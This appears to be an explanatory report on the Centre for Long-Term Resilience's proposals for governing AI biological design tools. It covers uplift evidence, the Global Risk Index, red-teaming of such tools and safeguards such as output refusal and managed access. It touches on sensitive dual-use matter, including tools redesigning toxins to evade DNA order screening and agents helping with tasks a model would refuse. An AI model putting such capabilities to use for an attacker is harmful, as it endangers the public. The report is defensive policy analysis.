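# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Proposals for Governing AI Biological Design Tools

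## What biological tools are and why CLTR thinks they could be misused

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank in Whitehall, London, that works on the UK government's capacity to deal with extreme risks. It has policy teams for biosecurity, artificial intelligence and risk management. Since 2023 it has argued that specialised AI tools for biology could help someone develop a biological weapon, and that policies written for chatbots would not cover them. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues (March 2024), recommended regular risk assessment of these tools, research into technical safeguards, and voluntary guidelines for the tools' developers.

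How much sense those requests make depends on what the tools can do, and for whom.

### Biological tools and frontier models

Smith and colleagues define biological tools (BTs) as narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data. Much of that data consists of sequences, the order of the building blocks in a protein or in a stretch of DNA or RNA. The best-known example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Knowing the shape is a large part of knowing what the protein does. Protein design tools work in the opposite direction. A biologist specifies a shape or function, and the tool proposes a sequence that should have it. Drug developers use these tools to look for proteins that bind to a disease target, and other researchers use them to make enzymes and biosensors.

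Many authors use the term "biological design tools" (BDTs) instead. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) defines these as tools trained on biological data that can help design new proteins or other biological agents. CLTR's term is broader because it also covers tools that only make predictions.

Frontier models, the leading general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents, differ from BTs in most of the ways that matter to a regulator. Their developers train them mainly on ordinary language. A few rich companies build them, and when Sandbrink compared the two classes in 2023, users reached most of the best ones through a website or programming interface that the company controlled. BTs come from university groups, companies and partnerships between the two, and most of their makers publish them for anyone to download. BTs also take more skill to use than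 chatbots, which anyone who can type a question can use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, says that a BT user often has to understand the biology, choose the right tool, work from a command line, prepare the inputs correctly, write custom scripts, interpret technical outputs and join several tools into one workflow.

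Sandbrink classified models by what goes into them and what comes out, rather than by how they work inside. Some protein design tools are technically language models, but Sandbrink counted them as design tools because they learn from and produce biological sequences.

Sandbrink also linked each class to a different danger. A chatbot spreads existing knowledge, so it lowers the barrier for people who have little of it. A design tool mostly helps people who are already skilled, such as a state programme or a well-funded group, to do something that nobody could do before. In Sandbrink's phrase, it raises the ceiling of capabilities, and with it the ceiling of harm. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws much the same distinction and expects BTs to need their own policy response.

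### The weapon development chain

On 18 October 2023 CLTR published *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose. In the accompanying summary, *Report launch*, they warned that without a calibrated understanding people might either overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. To avoid both errors, they divided the development of a biological weapon into steps, from malicious intention to deliberate release, and asked where and how AI tools might affect each one.

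Nelson and Anders Sandberg published an earlier scheme of this kind in 2020, which illustrates the steps. Someone forms a malicious intention and develops it into a biological idea. They turn the idea into data, such as a genome, and use the data to make something alive in a laboratory. They then have to grow it, test it and disperse it. Laying out the steps is useful because a step at which AI helps an attacker is also one at which somebody else might intervene.

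Nelson and Rose also sorted BTs into subcategories and asked what the tools can do, how mature those capabilities are, and which uses might carry a high risk of misuse. BlueDot Narrated's audio edition of *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development* describes subcategories for each stage from ideation to production. Maturity matters because an alarming capability that barely works calls for monitoring, but may call for more if it works reliably. CLTR and RAND Europe took this kind of sorting further in their 2025 Global Risk Index. Sorting helps decide which tools to examine, but judging how much a tool would help an attacker requires evidence about both the tool and the attacker.

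An attacker must complete every step, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one-in-ten chance of success at each of five steps. Its chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. If an AI tool makes one of those steps certain, the chance rises to one in 10,000. The risk is then ten times higher but still very small, and a fair amount of the disagreement about BTs stems from which of these descriptions people find more natural. The calculation also leaves out the ceiling of harm, since a tool could make a successful attack much worse without changing the odds of success.

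### What the tools can design

CLTR's worry is justified only if BTs give an attacker a capability he would otherwise lack, the lack of that capability was a real obstacle, and he can carry out the remaining steps of an attack.

In April 2024, for example, Rose told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that existing tools could help predict how a virus might evade human immunity (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Vaccine designers want the same predictions, so it is hard to call the tool itself dangerous.

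Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, doubted that such capabilities yet posed much risk. The thirteen authors, who came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and elsewhere, reviewed the published research on whether language models help attackers find information and plan, and whether BTs help them make something harmful. They found four trials of language models. One used students and had no comparison group, and the researchers reported that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible. RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail for anyone to judge it.

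The review cites no comparable trial for BTs. Its conclusion that they pose no immediate risk rests on how they perform in legitimate work. Drug researchers had found AlphaFold's predicted structures less useful than experimental ones in computer searches for molecules that bind to a protein. The data needed for better tools is expensive to produce, and companies own much of it. Peppin and colleagues also knew of no case of anyone using a BT to cause real-world harm. This is decent evidence that the tools of 2024 were brittle, but it is weaker evidence about misuse. Weapons don't have to meet the safety requirements that drugs do, so a tool that fails at drug design would not necessarily fail at weapon design.

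*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025 by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, assessed AI biological tools on three design problems. It found that the tools could already design single molecules, such as proteins and toxins, and that someone might use them to redesign a known toxin so that it escaped the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. It found that their ability to make an existing pathogen more virulent was limited by small, noisy datasets and by the number of interacting factors that determine virulence. It concluded that current tools could not design a new virus from scratch.

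The committee's explanation was mostly about data. AlphaFold learned from several hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Public databases hold more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes Covid-19, but researchers have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. A model cannot learn which sequences lead to which behaviour if nobody has recorded the behaviour. Records are comparatively good for the harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, but even there engineers generate many candidates and test them in repeated rounds.

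In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs worked in the laboratory. This was arguably the first instance of AI-enabled design of fully replicating infectious agents, which the National Academies committee had named as a development to watch for. It is still far from designing a human pathogen. Phage genomes are tiny, the researchers started from one of the most thoroughly studied viruses in biology, and most of their designs failed. The committee's formal conclusion still holds because it concerned agents with epidemic or pandemic potential, but its broader remark that the tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus now needs a qualification.

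### Whether design was the obstacle

A new capability makes little difference to an attacker who is held back by something else. The National Academies committee thought attackers would be held back by the extensive resources needed to build and test a weapon, and it wrote that BTs do not affect the bottleneck in physical production. But the committee also observed that the tools help researchers pick out promising designs, which cuts laboratory testing to "a potentially manageable number" of rounds. These statements are in tension, because if testing takes extensive resources and a tool reduces the amount needed, the tool eases the bottleneck to some degree, even though production and delivery remain as hard as before.

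Past attempts to make biological weapons suggest that design was seldom the obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Its lead researcher had a doctorate in virology, but the effort failed. Sandbrink thinks the most likely reason for one of the failures was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written protocols leave out. Aum was working with known agents, so a tool for designing new ones would not have solved its problem.

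CLTR and its critics draw opposite conclusions from the fact that state programmes are among those best able to use BTs. Peppin and colleagues argue that BTs are so demanding that the risk is mostly confined to states and other sophisticated users, which they think makes the problem smaller and easier to monitor. Sandbrink sees these as exactly the actors who could use BTs to cause worse harm than was possible before. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at CLTR, told 80,000 Hours that people should be "deeply concerned" about AI helping even a state such as Russia to build something worse than anyone has yet seen.

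It is unresolved whether design tools could make pathogens more dangerous than evolution has. Some biologists have proposed that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease, and Sandbrink suggests that design tools might overcome it. The National Academies committee is more sceptical. It argues that human viruses have had hundreds of thousands of years to evolve their traits, and that many already carry about as much mutation as they can tolerate, so most changes are likely to affect their fitness. Moulange answers that engineers make materials much stronger than anything in nature, so nature does not set the limit. That seems right in principle, but it is little guide to how difficult the task would be with a virus, which must copy itself inside a host that is fighting back. No published experiment settles the question, and it would be alarming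 if someone ran one.

### The rest of the chain, and what agents change

CLTR does not claim that a BT is enough by itself for an attack. Rose told the Science and Technology Committee that a tool provides "just one piece of enabling information", that an attacker has to carry out an entire pathway, and that she would not expect someone with an undergraduate training in biology to manage the more sophisticated engineering. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They ask researchers to study the whole chain instead of testing models in isolation, and to pay more attention to models made specifically for biology. Nelson and Rose had made a very similar argument a year earlier. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, and Peppin and colleagues thank Moulange, among others, for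 comments.

The help an attacker could get with the other steps has grown since 2024, and most of it comes from frontier models. The trials that found no significant benefit from chatbots used models that are now several generations old, and they tested planning, not laboratory work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated user. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from about 100 experts, recorded that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those test results fall far short of demonstrating such help, but they also differ greatly from the null results of 2024. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University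 of Virginia commentary on the safety report, calls the year's change "a fundamental shift".

AI agents are more directly relevant to BTs. An agent is a frontier model that can plan, remember, operate other software and carry out a long task with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum brief explains how an agent might replace the expertise that a BT demands. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks a suitable tool, formats the inputs, runs the tool, handles errors and explains the output in words. It may then feed that output to another tool. An agent can therefore make existing capabilities easier to use without advancing biology. RAND researchers found in June 2026 that agents could already do the initial work of selecting and operating several BTs. The Forum expects agents to coordinate longer workflows soon, possibly including experiments in cloud laboratories,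 which carry out work for remote customers.

If that is right, the division between chatbots that help novices and design tools that help experts begins to fail, because it depended on BTs being hard to use. Moulange expects the change to reach ordinary science too. He said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he thinks people will soon be sending their biology questions to AI agents.

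It is unclear how far this goes. The Forum calls its brief preliminary, bases it on conversations with experts, many of them from its own member companies, and presents most of its claims as possibilities. Agents most clearly replace computational skill, so someone who gets a perfect design from one would still have to carry out every physical step.

### A general-purpose model that designs proteins

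On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design proteins, as some BTs do. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on these designs bound to their targets in five cases. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

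GPT-6 is not a biological tool by CLTR's definition, because it is not narrow. Under Sandbrink's test, its training places it with the language models, but its output in this case places it with the design tools. GPT-6 is not an isolated case. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an earlier OpenAI model with its biological content filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. A frontier model can therefore operate a BT, do some of a BT's work itself, or build a new one.

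CLTR defines biological tools by how their developers made them. That worked well in 2024, when only models made that way could do this sort of design. A rule for narrow tools trained on biological data would now miss a general model with the same ability. This gap matters less because a few large companies make such models and governments already test them for biological risks. CLTR's original complaint still applies, since a government could test every frontier model in the world and learn nothing about a specialised tool that a university group posted online last month. But Smith and colleagues also expected general models and specialised tools to need different interventions, and that position is harder to maintain when an agent and a biological tool are parts of the same workflow. Nelson and Rose's 2023 proposal handles this better than the later definition because it sorts systems by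 what they can do, how well they do it and who might misuse them, and these criteria apply to GPT-6 as readily as to AlphaFold.

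## Why CLTR prefers risk assessment to model evaluation

CLTR published three recommendations on 27 March 2024. The first was that the government should regularly review the whole range of BTs and judge how far they could help someone misuse biology. The reviewers would read journal articles and less formal publications, such as technical reports, and consult experts, but they would not run the tools.

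In a summary heading, CLTR assigns this work to the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, but in the text below it CLTR asks the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to lead. AISI is part of DSIT, so the difference may only be in wording.

Smith and colleagues expected the review to keep the government informed about the tools, help it decide which standards should apply to each, and guide research into safeguards. They did not ask for regulation, because they thought nobody yet understood the risks or the remedies well enough to draft rules with the right scope.

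Governments and AI companies usually examine frontier models more directly, through model evaluation. In an automated evaluation, a computer gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. In red-teaming, people try to draw harmful information out of the model. AISI was already evaluating frontier models, and the leading companies had agreed to let it do so before release. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues advised against extending this programme to BTs as a first step.

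### The case against starting with tests

Testers can put much the same questions to all chatbots because they all take in and return text, but BTs have no such common format. A tester could ask a protein design tool for a novel toxin, but the same test would be meaningless for a genome assembly tool, which pieces a genome together from fragments. Each kind of tool also takes its own expertise to run well, and a tester who runs it badly will underestimate what it can do. A government that wanted to evaluate BTs in general would have to build many separate tests and find specialists for each.

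AISI could limit its testing to the riskiest tools if it knew which they were. It can find the leading frontier models by watching a few companies and looking for the largest training runs. BT developers are so scattered that Smith and colleagues saw no clear way to predict which would produce a tool that needed testing. They also thought nobody understood the threat well enough to choose tools by how dangerous they were. A protein design tool might help an attacker make a more harmful agent, while a tool that simulates experiments might reduce the testing the attacker has to do. Nobody knows which kind of help matters more, because nobody has established which step in developing a weapon is hardest. The answer may also vary with the attacker. A poorly resourced group might gain most from cheaper ways to make a known pathogen, while a well-resourced group might gain most from help designing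 a new one.

Testing can also be dangerous. Halstead explains that this is a bigger problem for BTs than for chatbots, because red-teaming a chatbot is mostly about whether it will pass on to a novice what experts already know. Red-teaming a BT may require finding out whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet, such as the design of a deadlier virus, and checking the design could mean making the virus. A test may also require the tester to complete a task that a weapon developer would have to complete, as Smith and colleagues point out, so writing the test means writing down how to do the task.

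That objection is serious, but it does not rule out every test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used protein design tools to produce variants of harmful proteins, and found that the software DNA manufacturers use to check orders did not reliably flag them. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software caught far more of the variants. A literature review could hardly have found a weakness that nobody had published, and testing for it seems to have improved the defences.

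### Why training compute is a poor guide

A frontier model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, predicts its capabilities fairly well, so a government can set a compute threshold and look closely at any model above it.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used this method. It required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above the biological threshold had to describe their development plans and how they were managing risk, including any efforts to identify dangerous capabilities and to protect the model from theft.

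AlphaFold 2, one of the most influential BTs, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. This is about one thirty-third of the order's biological threshold and one 33,000th of its general one. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over 3,000 times AlphaFold 2's total. When Halstead wrote, only three publicly known models appeared to exceed even the order's biological threshold.

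The AlphaFold 2 example shows that a developer can build a leading tool with very little compute, so a dangerous tool could also fall far below the compute threshold, though it doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 itself is dangerous. A government could lower the threshold, but it would then presumably cover a great many harmless models and still have no way of ranking them. Halstead leaves open how well compute predicts what BTs can do, and expects it to be a less reliable guide to risk for BTs than for language models, partly because BTs are so varied. Compute might be a better guide among tools of a single kind.

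The US thresholds lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a research hackathon, found no equivalent replacement for the order's provisions on AI and biosecurity. Anyone writing new rules would still have to decide which tools to cover. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the UK, describes one option, which is to identify the design tools with the greatest potential for risk and require an assessment and suitable safeguards for each. To do that, a regulator would first need the kind of information that CLTR's review is meant to collect.

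### From broad review to automated tests

CLTR proposed reviewing the literature and consulting experts first, and testing tools only where that was not enough. Reviewers would survey many sub-categories of BT and pick out those that looked riskiest. Often this would give the government enough information to make a decision without any testing. Where it did not, red-teamers would probe tools from the risky sub-categories. If they got harmful information out of a tool, that finding could become the basis of an automated test for later models. The results of automated tests might also help red-teamers decide what to probe next. For example, if a tool gave harmful information in one domain, they might examine it more closely in another.

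Smith and colleagues thought it unclear whether the later stages, which involved evaluating BTs, would be "valuable or advisable", given the expense and the hazards. They wanted to decide as the risk assessments came in.

One of CLTR's arguments is weaker than CLTR suggests. If the threat is too poorly understood to choose which tools to test, it is also too poorly understood to score tools from their publications, because reviewers must also decide which capabilities would matter to an attacker. The advantage of risk assessment is that reading about a tool costs little and creates little new hazard, so reviewers can look at many tools and tolerate some mistakes.

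Halstead recommended much the same first step, after Smith, Moulange and Nelson had commented on drafts of his article. He proposed that governments list the dangerous capabilities a tool might have, estimate how much risk each would add, and then search the literature for evidence of those capabilities. He also thought governments should keep the results private, because even a summary of published work can draw attention to dangerous information.

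### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 CLTR and RAND Europe, the European arm of the research organisation RAND, carried out such an assessment themselves. They wanted to describe the current tools, develop a method others could repeat, and identify which tools deserved closer study. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a RAND Europe presentation, sets out the steps.

The team first divided BTs into eight categories. Four cover tools that design or modify proteins, small biomolecules, genomes, and viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells). Two cover tools that predict the properties of pathogens or how pathogens interact with their hosts. Of the last two, one covers immune system modelling and vaccine design, and the other covers the design, simulation and automation of experiments.

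A literature search then produced 890 tools, experts suggested 196 more, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131 from 76 countries. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) The team shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, or be among the most advanced of their kind. From these it chose a "minimal set" of 57, balanced to include different tasks, types of tool, architectures and misuse-relevant capabilities.

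The team scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined these into a composite score. It also recorded when and where developers had released each tool, how much the tool might change, and which steps of the weapon development chain it could affect. The team rated 13 tools Red and recommended action on them. It rated another 15 Amber, which means they warrant case-by-case follow-up assessment, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Manlangit and colleagues note that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action.

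Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. This may partly reflect the method, since availability counts towards the composite score and makes an open tool more likely to be rated Red than a closed tool with the same capabilities. Chan and colleagues also report a result that avoids this problem. They found no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility across the assessed tools, so developers of the more worrying tools did not seem to restrict them more than other developers did. With only 57 tools, the team could have missed a weak relationship, but they would probably have seen one if developers had been routinely holding back their riskiest work.

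### What the 23 per cent describes

Thirteen tools out of 57 is 23%, the figure from the index that people are most likely to repeat. It would be wrong to say that 23% of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more carefully calls it a share of "the highest-performing tools", but this is still slightly imprecise, because the team chose the final 57 for variety rather than simply taking the best performers.

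| Group of tools | Number | The 13 Red tools as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tools found | 1,131 | 1.1% |
| Shortlist with potential frontier capabilities | 367 | 3.5% |
| Tools assessed | 57 | 22.8% |

The smaller percentages are not estimates of how many tools are dangerous either, because the team never scored 1,074 of the tools, including 310 on the shortlist. If the 57 it did score were typical of the shortlist, the shortlist would contain about 84 Red tools, but the team did not choose them at random, so there is no strong reason to think they were typical. The safest conclusion is that at least 13 tools met the team's standard for action in 2025, and the full number could be much higher.

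This also makes the percentage a bad measure of change. A second edition with a different shortlist could report 15% or 35% even if no tool had become safer or more dangerous. To measure a trend, the assessors would have to choose tools by the same rule each time or score some of the same tools again.

The team scored about 5% of the tools it found, and selected them using expert judgement about which tools and capabilities mattered. This is awkward for CLTR's original argument, in which Smith and colleagues wrote that risk assessments need so few resources that nobody would have to pick out a small subset of tools. The team did cover all eight categories, though, which would have been very difficult with hands-on tests.

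### What the literature leaves out

A paper about a BT describes how well the tool did on tasks its developers chose, usually with skilled users. A reviewer has to guess how well it would do on a task that interests an attacker, and the guess can be too high. Chan and colleagues warn that models can do well on some sequence benchmarks by picking up simple statistical features, such as sequence length, without having learned much biology.

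A risk assessment can also rate a model too low. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Anyone who relied on their account might have concluded that the model was of little use for work on such viruses. Other researchers then trained it further on the missing kind of data, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. A later review would include that result, but only because someone had run the test and published it.

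Some tools barely appear in the literature. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that companies such as Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models. This may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it harder for governments to know what the models can do. Outside testers would have the same difficulty unless the companies gave them access.

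The index also falls short of the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues wanted. The team mapped the tools to steps in the chain, but its composite score for capability, maturity and availability does not estimate how much a tool raises the chance of an attack or weigh the tool's benefits. The team seems to accept this, since Zakaria recommends adding threat modelling and cost–benefit analysis to future assessments.

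Outsiders have little chance to check the results because the index does not name the 57 tools. To find out which laws applied to the tools, Manlangit and colleagues had to make a substitute list from the research group Epoch AI's database of protein engineering models. They could match 42 models to American institutions and 11 to British ones, but some influential tools were missing from the data or listed under another heading. They took the omission of names from the index to be a deliberate precaution and followed it in their own paper. Withholding the names is probably the right choice, because a public list of Red tools would help people who want to misuse them, but it means readers have to take 13 ratings on trust.

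### Keeping the assessment current

Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and developers had released almost as many BTs in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. An assessment of such a field goes out of date quickly. It can also go out of date when the tools stay the same, if AI agents make them easier to use, as the Frontier Model Forum expects.

RAND itself calls the existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive", so it is developing a platform, the Risk Index Observatory, to track BTs continuously. RAND eventually wants automated web searches to find new tools in near real time. A specialised language model would then read their technical descriptions and help with a first screening, so that experts could focus on the tools that seemed to need their attention. The public would see summaries on a website, while trusted government users would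 see detailed assessments. Officials could therefore examine the reasoning behind a rating without it being made public, but independent researchers would still have no access to it.

RAND also plans a calculator for developers, which would estimate a tool's risk and suggest voluntary safeguards based on the tool's characteristics and how they intend to release it. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. The calculator could reach small university groups that governments don't know about, but they would have to choose to use it and answer accurately.

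*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes another way to keep up, the "if–then" approach from the National Academies report. Observers decide beforehand which developments would signal a new capability, then watch for them. This could work well alongside a regular review. A team that reassesses the field once a year could miss something important for eleven months, but with a list of warning signs it would know when to reassess early.

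### Testing the priority tools

A tool's real capability may differ from its reported capability, and reading the literature faster does not solve this problem. Zakaria's recommendations therefore include urgent, deeper assessment of the priority tools, with both evaluations and red-teaming. This is the next stage in the sequence CLTR laid out in 2024, and it suggests that the index team did not think it had learned enough from the literature about the tools that worried it most.

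Other researchers want much broader testing. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* argues that the lack of reliable benchmarks for BTs is a problem for science as well as security, because biologists cannot easily tell which tool is best for a job. It proposes standard computer-based tests that use data already checked in a laboratory. Such tests would be cheaper than new experiments and, with carefully chosen tasks, safer. But they would share some weaknesses of the published benchmarks. Chan and colleagues caution that success on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory, and that developers can tune a model to do well on a known test.

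CLTR's practical objection has also weakened since 2024. Smith and colleagues doubted that testers could master so many different tools, but an agent that can select and run several of them could do some of that work. A single team might then cover more kinds of BT than it could by hand. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to test an agent together with its tools, since the combination may be more capable than the model alone and may help with tasks the model would refuse. AISI already tests frontier models, so it could build on that experience.

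The objection about hazardous information, however, has become stronger. If an agent can run a test with little effort, other people can easily repeat it. A successful attempt to get something dangerous out of a BT is then more useful to attackers, because they no longer need much skill to reproduce it. Before testing any of the 13 Red tools, evaluators would need to decide who may see the method and results, and when to stop.

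## Technical safeguards, access limits and voluntary guidelines

In March 2024 there were few options for dealing with a tool that a review had found worrying. CLTR's second recommendation was for the government to fund and carry out research into technical safeguards, which are restrictions that developers build into a model or into how they offer it to users. Smith and colleagues asked AISI to include BTs in its foundational research on AI safety, and asked UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, to invest in the same work.

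As examples, CLTR suggested that a BT might be able to refuse to output harmful sequences, refuse inputs related to pathogens with high pandemic risk, or reserve some capabilities for certain users. The third option limits access, but CLTR listed it, like the other two, as something to develop and test. It did not ask for a law requiring developers to restrict access.

### What a tool could refuse

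Drawing on interviews with more than 20 experts, the NTI paper *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tool might block harmful outputs. Software would compare each design with a database of sequences, structures or functions found in pathogens, and the tool would withhold any design that matched or flag it for someone to check. Companies that make synthetic DNA already screen orders in a similar way.

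Screening designs against a database of dangerous structures and functions works best when the designs resemble something known, but design tools are appealing largely because they can propose proteins unlike any in nature. To catch those, the software would have to predict a protein's function from its sequence, which is still an open scientific problem. Carter and colleagues think it would be more practical to screen for families of sequences that perform the same worrying function. A great many developers would also need a copy of the database, which could help an attacker, especially if it went beyond what is widely known.

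Refusing inputs avoids part of this difficulty, because it should be easier to recognise a known pathogen in a request than to judge a new design. But most people who study dangerous pathogens are trying to stop them, so a tool that refused every request about a pandemic virus would turn away vaccine developers. A submitted sequence doesn't show who sent it or why. Input refusals are therefore likely to be acceptable only if the tool's host also knows something about its users, which CLTR's third example addresses.

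Developers can also try to keep a capability out of a model by leaving some data out of its training. The evidence on this is mixed. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed viral and other worrying sequences from the training data of the version they released openly. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from the US-based Engineering Biology Research Consortium, reports that this did little harm to the model's general performance but made it much worse at predicting the fitness of viruses. The developers of OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, left broad groups of protein shapes out of the training data, but the model still did nearly as well on them.

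These findings are compatible. All proteins fold by similar rules, so a model can learn about folding from whichever proteins are in its training data, while the fitness of a virus may depend on information found only in viral data. If that is the explanation, the same safeguard could work for one kind of BT and fail for another, so researchers would have to test it on each kind.

### Open weights

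Once a developer publishes a tool's weights, anyone who downloads them can alter the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot detect this or take the copy back. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that open weights are incompatible with restricting access or checking who users are, and that they undermine many other safeguards. New safeguards would come too late for the Red tools in the Global Risk Index that are already fully open source.

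Keeping the weights private also protects a BT less than it protects a frontier model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that a competent user with a model's code and training data can produce an equivalent model if they can afford the computing. This would be very expensive for a frontier model, but Moulange and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training RoseTTAFold, a popular tool for predicting protein structures, would cost about $10,000. A developer who wants to restrict a tool that is so cheap to train may also have to withhold some of the data or code.

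Researchers are working on safeguards that would still work after a model is openly released. One idea is to make a model's safeguards and its design ability depend on each other, so that removing the safeguards would also damage the design ability. Another is to attach a signed record to each design showing which tool produced it and how. A DNA manufacturer could check this record before filling an order. A user could discard the record, but if most honest customers supplied one, manufacturers might question orders without one. Carter and colleagues consider such ideas potentially feasible but say they need much more development and testing.

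Few developers of specialised tools have tried any safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools had them. Epoch AI later surveyed 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards in 3.2%. The two figures are not directly comparable because Epoch's sample included frontier language models, 95% of which had safeguards. Among the other models the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Most of these relied on safety training or filtered data. Only about one filtered inputs or outputs during use, which is the method in CLTR's first two examples.

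Epoch counted only the safeguards that developers had documented, and did not assess whether they worked. Many BTs are harmless and need no safeguard, which makes the low percentage less alarming. The survey's figures on risk assessment are more worrying. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented pre-release assessment, and 60% of those were frontier language models, so only about a dozen other models had one. Most developers who released a tool without safeguards had apparently not recorded any formal check on whether it needed them.

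### Managed access in practice

Under managed access, what a user can do with a tool depends on how risky the tool is and what the user can show about themselves. Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI after interviews and a workshop with developers and biosecurity experts. It sorts tools into four levels by their potential for misuse. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, or if it can produce designs very different from anything in nature or works across many kinds of organism.

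The developer can give users the full model or keep it on a server and let them use it through an application programming interface (API). Checks on API users can be lighter than checks on those who receive the full model, because the developer can watch for unusual activity and keep the safeguards in place.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
| --- | --- | --- |
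| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A university group might build a model that redesigns the adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, so that the treatment still works in patients already immune to the virus. Carter and Butchello give a model like this as an example of level 3. The ability to evade immunity would be worrying in a tool for dangerous viruses, but this model is unlikely to work on other viruses.

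The group puts the model on a server. A doctoral student in a gene therapy laboratory registers with her university email address, and she can request designs once the group confirms that the address works and that her laboratory has a legitimate interest in such tools. A year later she wants to adapt the model to her own data and asks for a full copy. Someone in the group speaks to her by video or checks her identity document, looks up her publications and asks why she needs the model. She signs a licence that forbids her to share the model. At level 4 she would also have had to show evidence of a specific project, such as a grant, while at level 1 she could have downloaded the model without giving her name.

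None of this is a burden for the student, but the university group now has to staff the checks and pay for the server, perhaps for years after its grant has ended. Academic laboratories get little or no money to maintain finished projects, and many release their tools openly, partly so that they stay available when the funding stops and the staff leave. Cost was one reason Rivera concluded in September 2025 that managed access was not the right control for current BTs. Another was that nobody had defined the threats clearly enough to say which tools needed it. Rivera also thought it would hinder researchers who want to inspect, improve or build on a tool.

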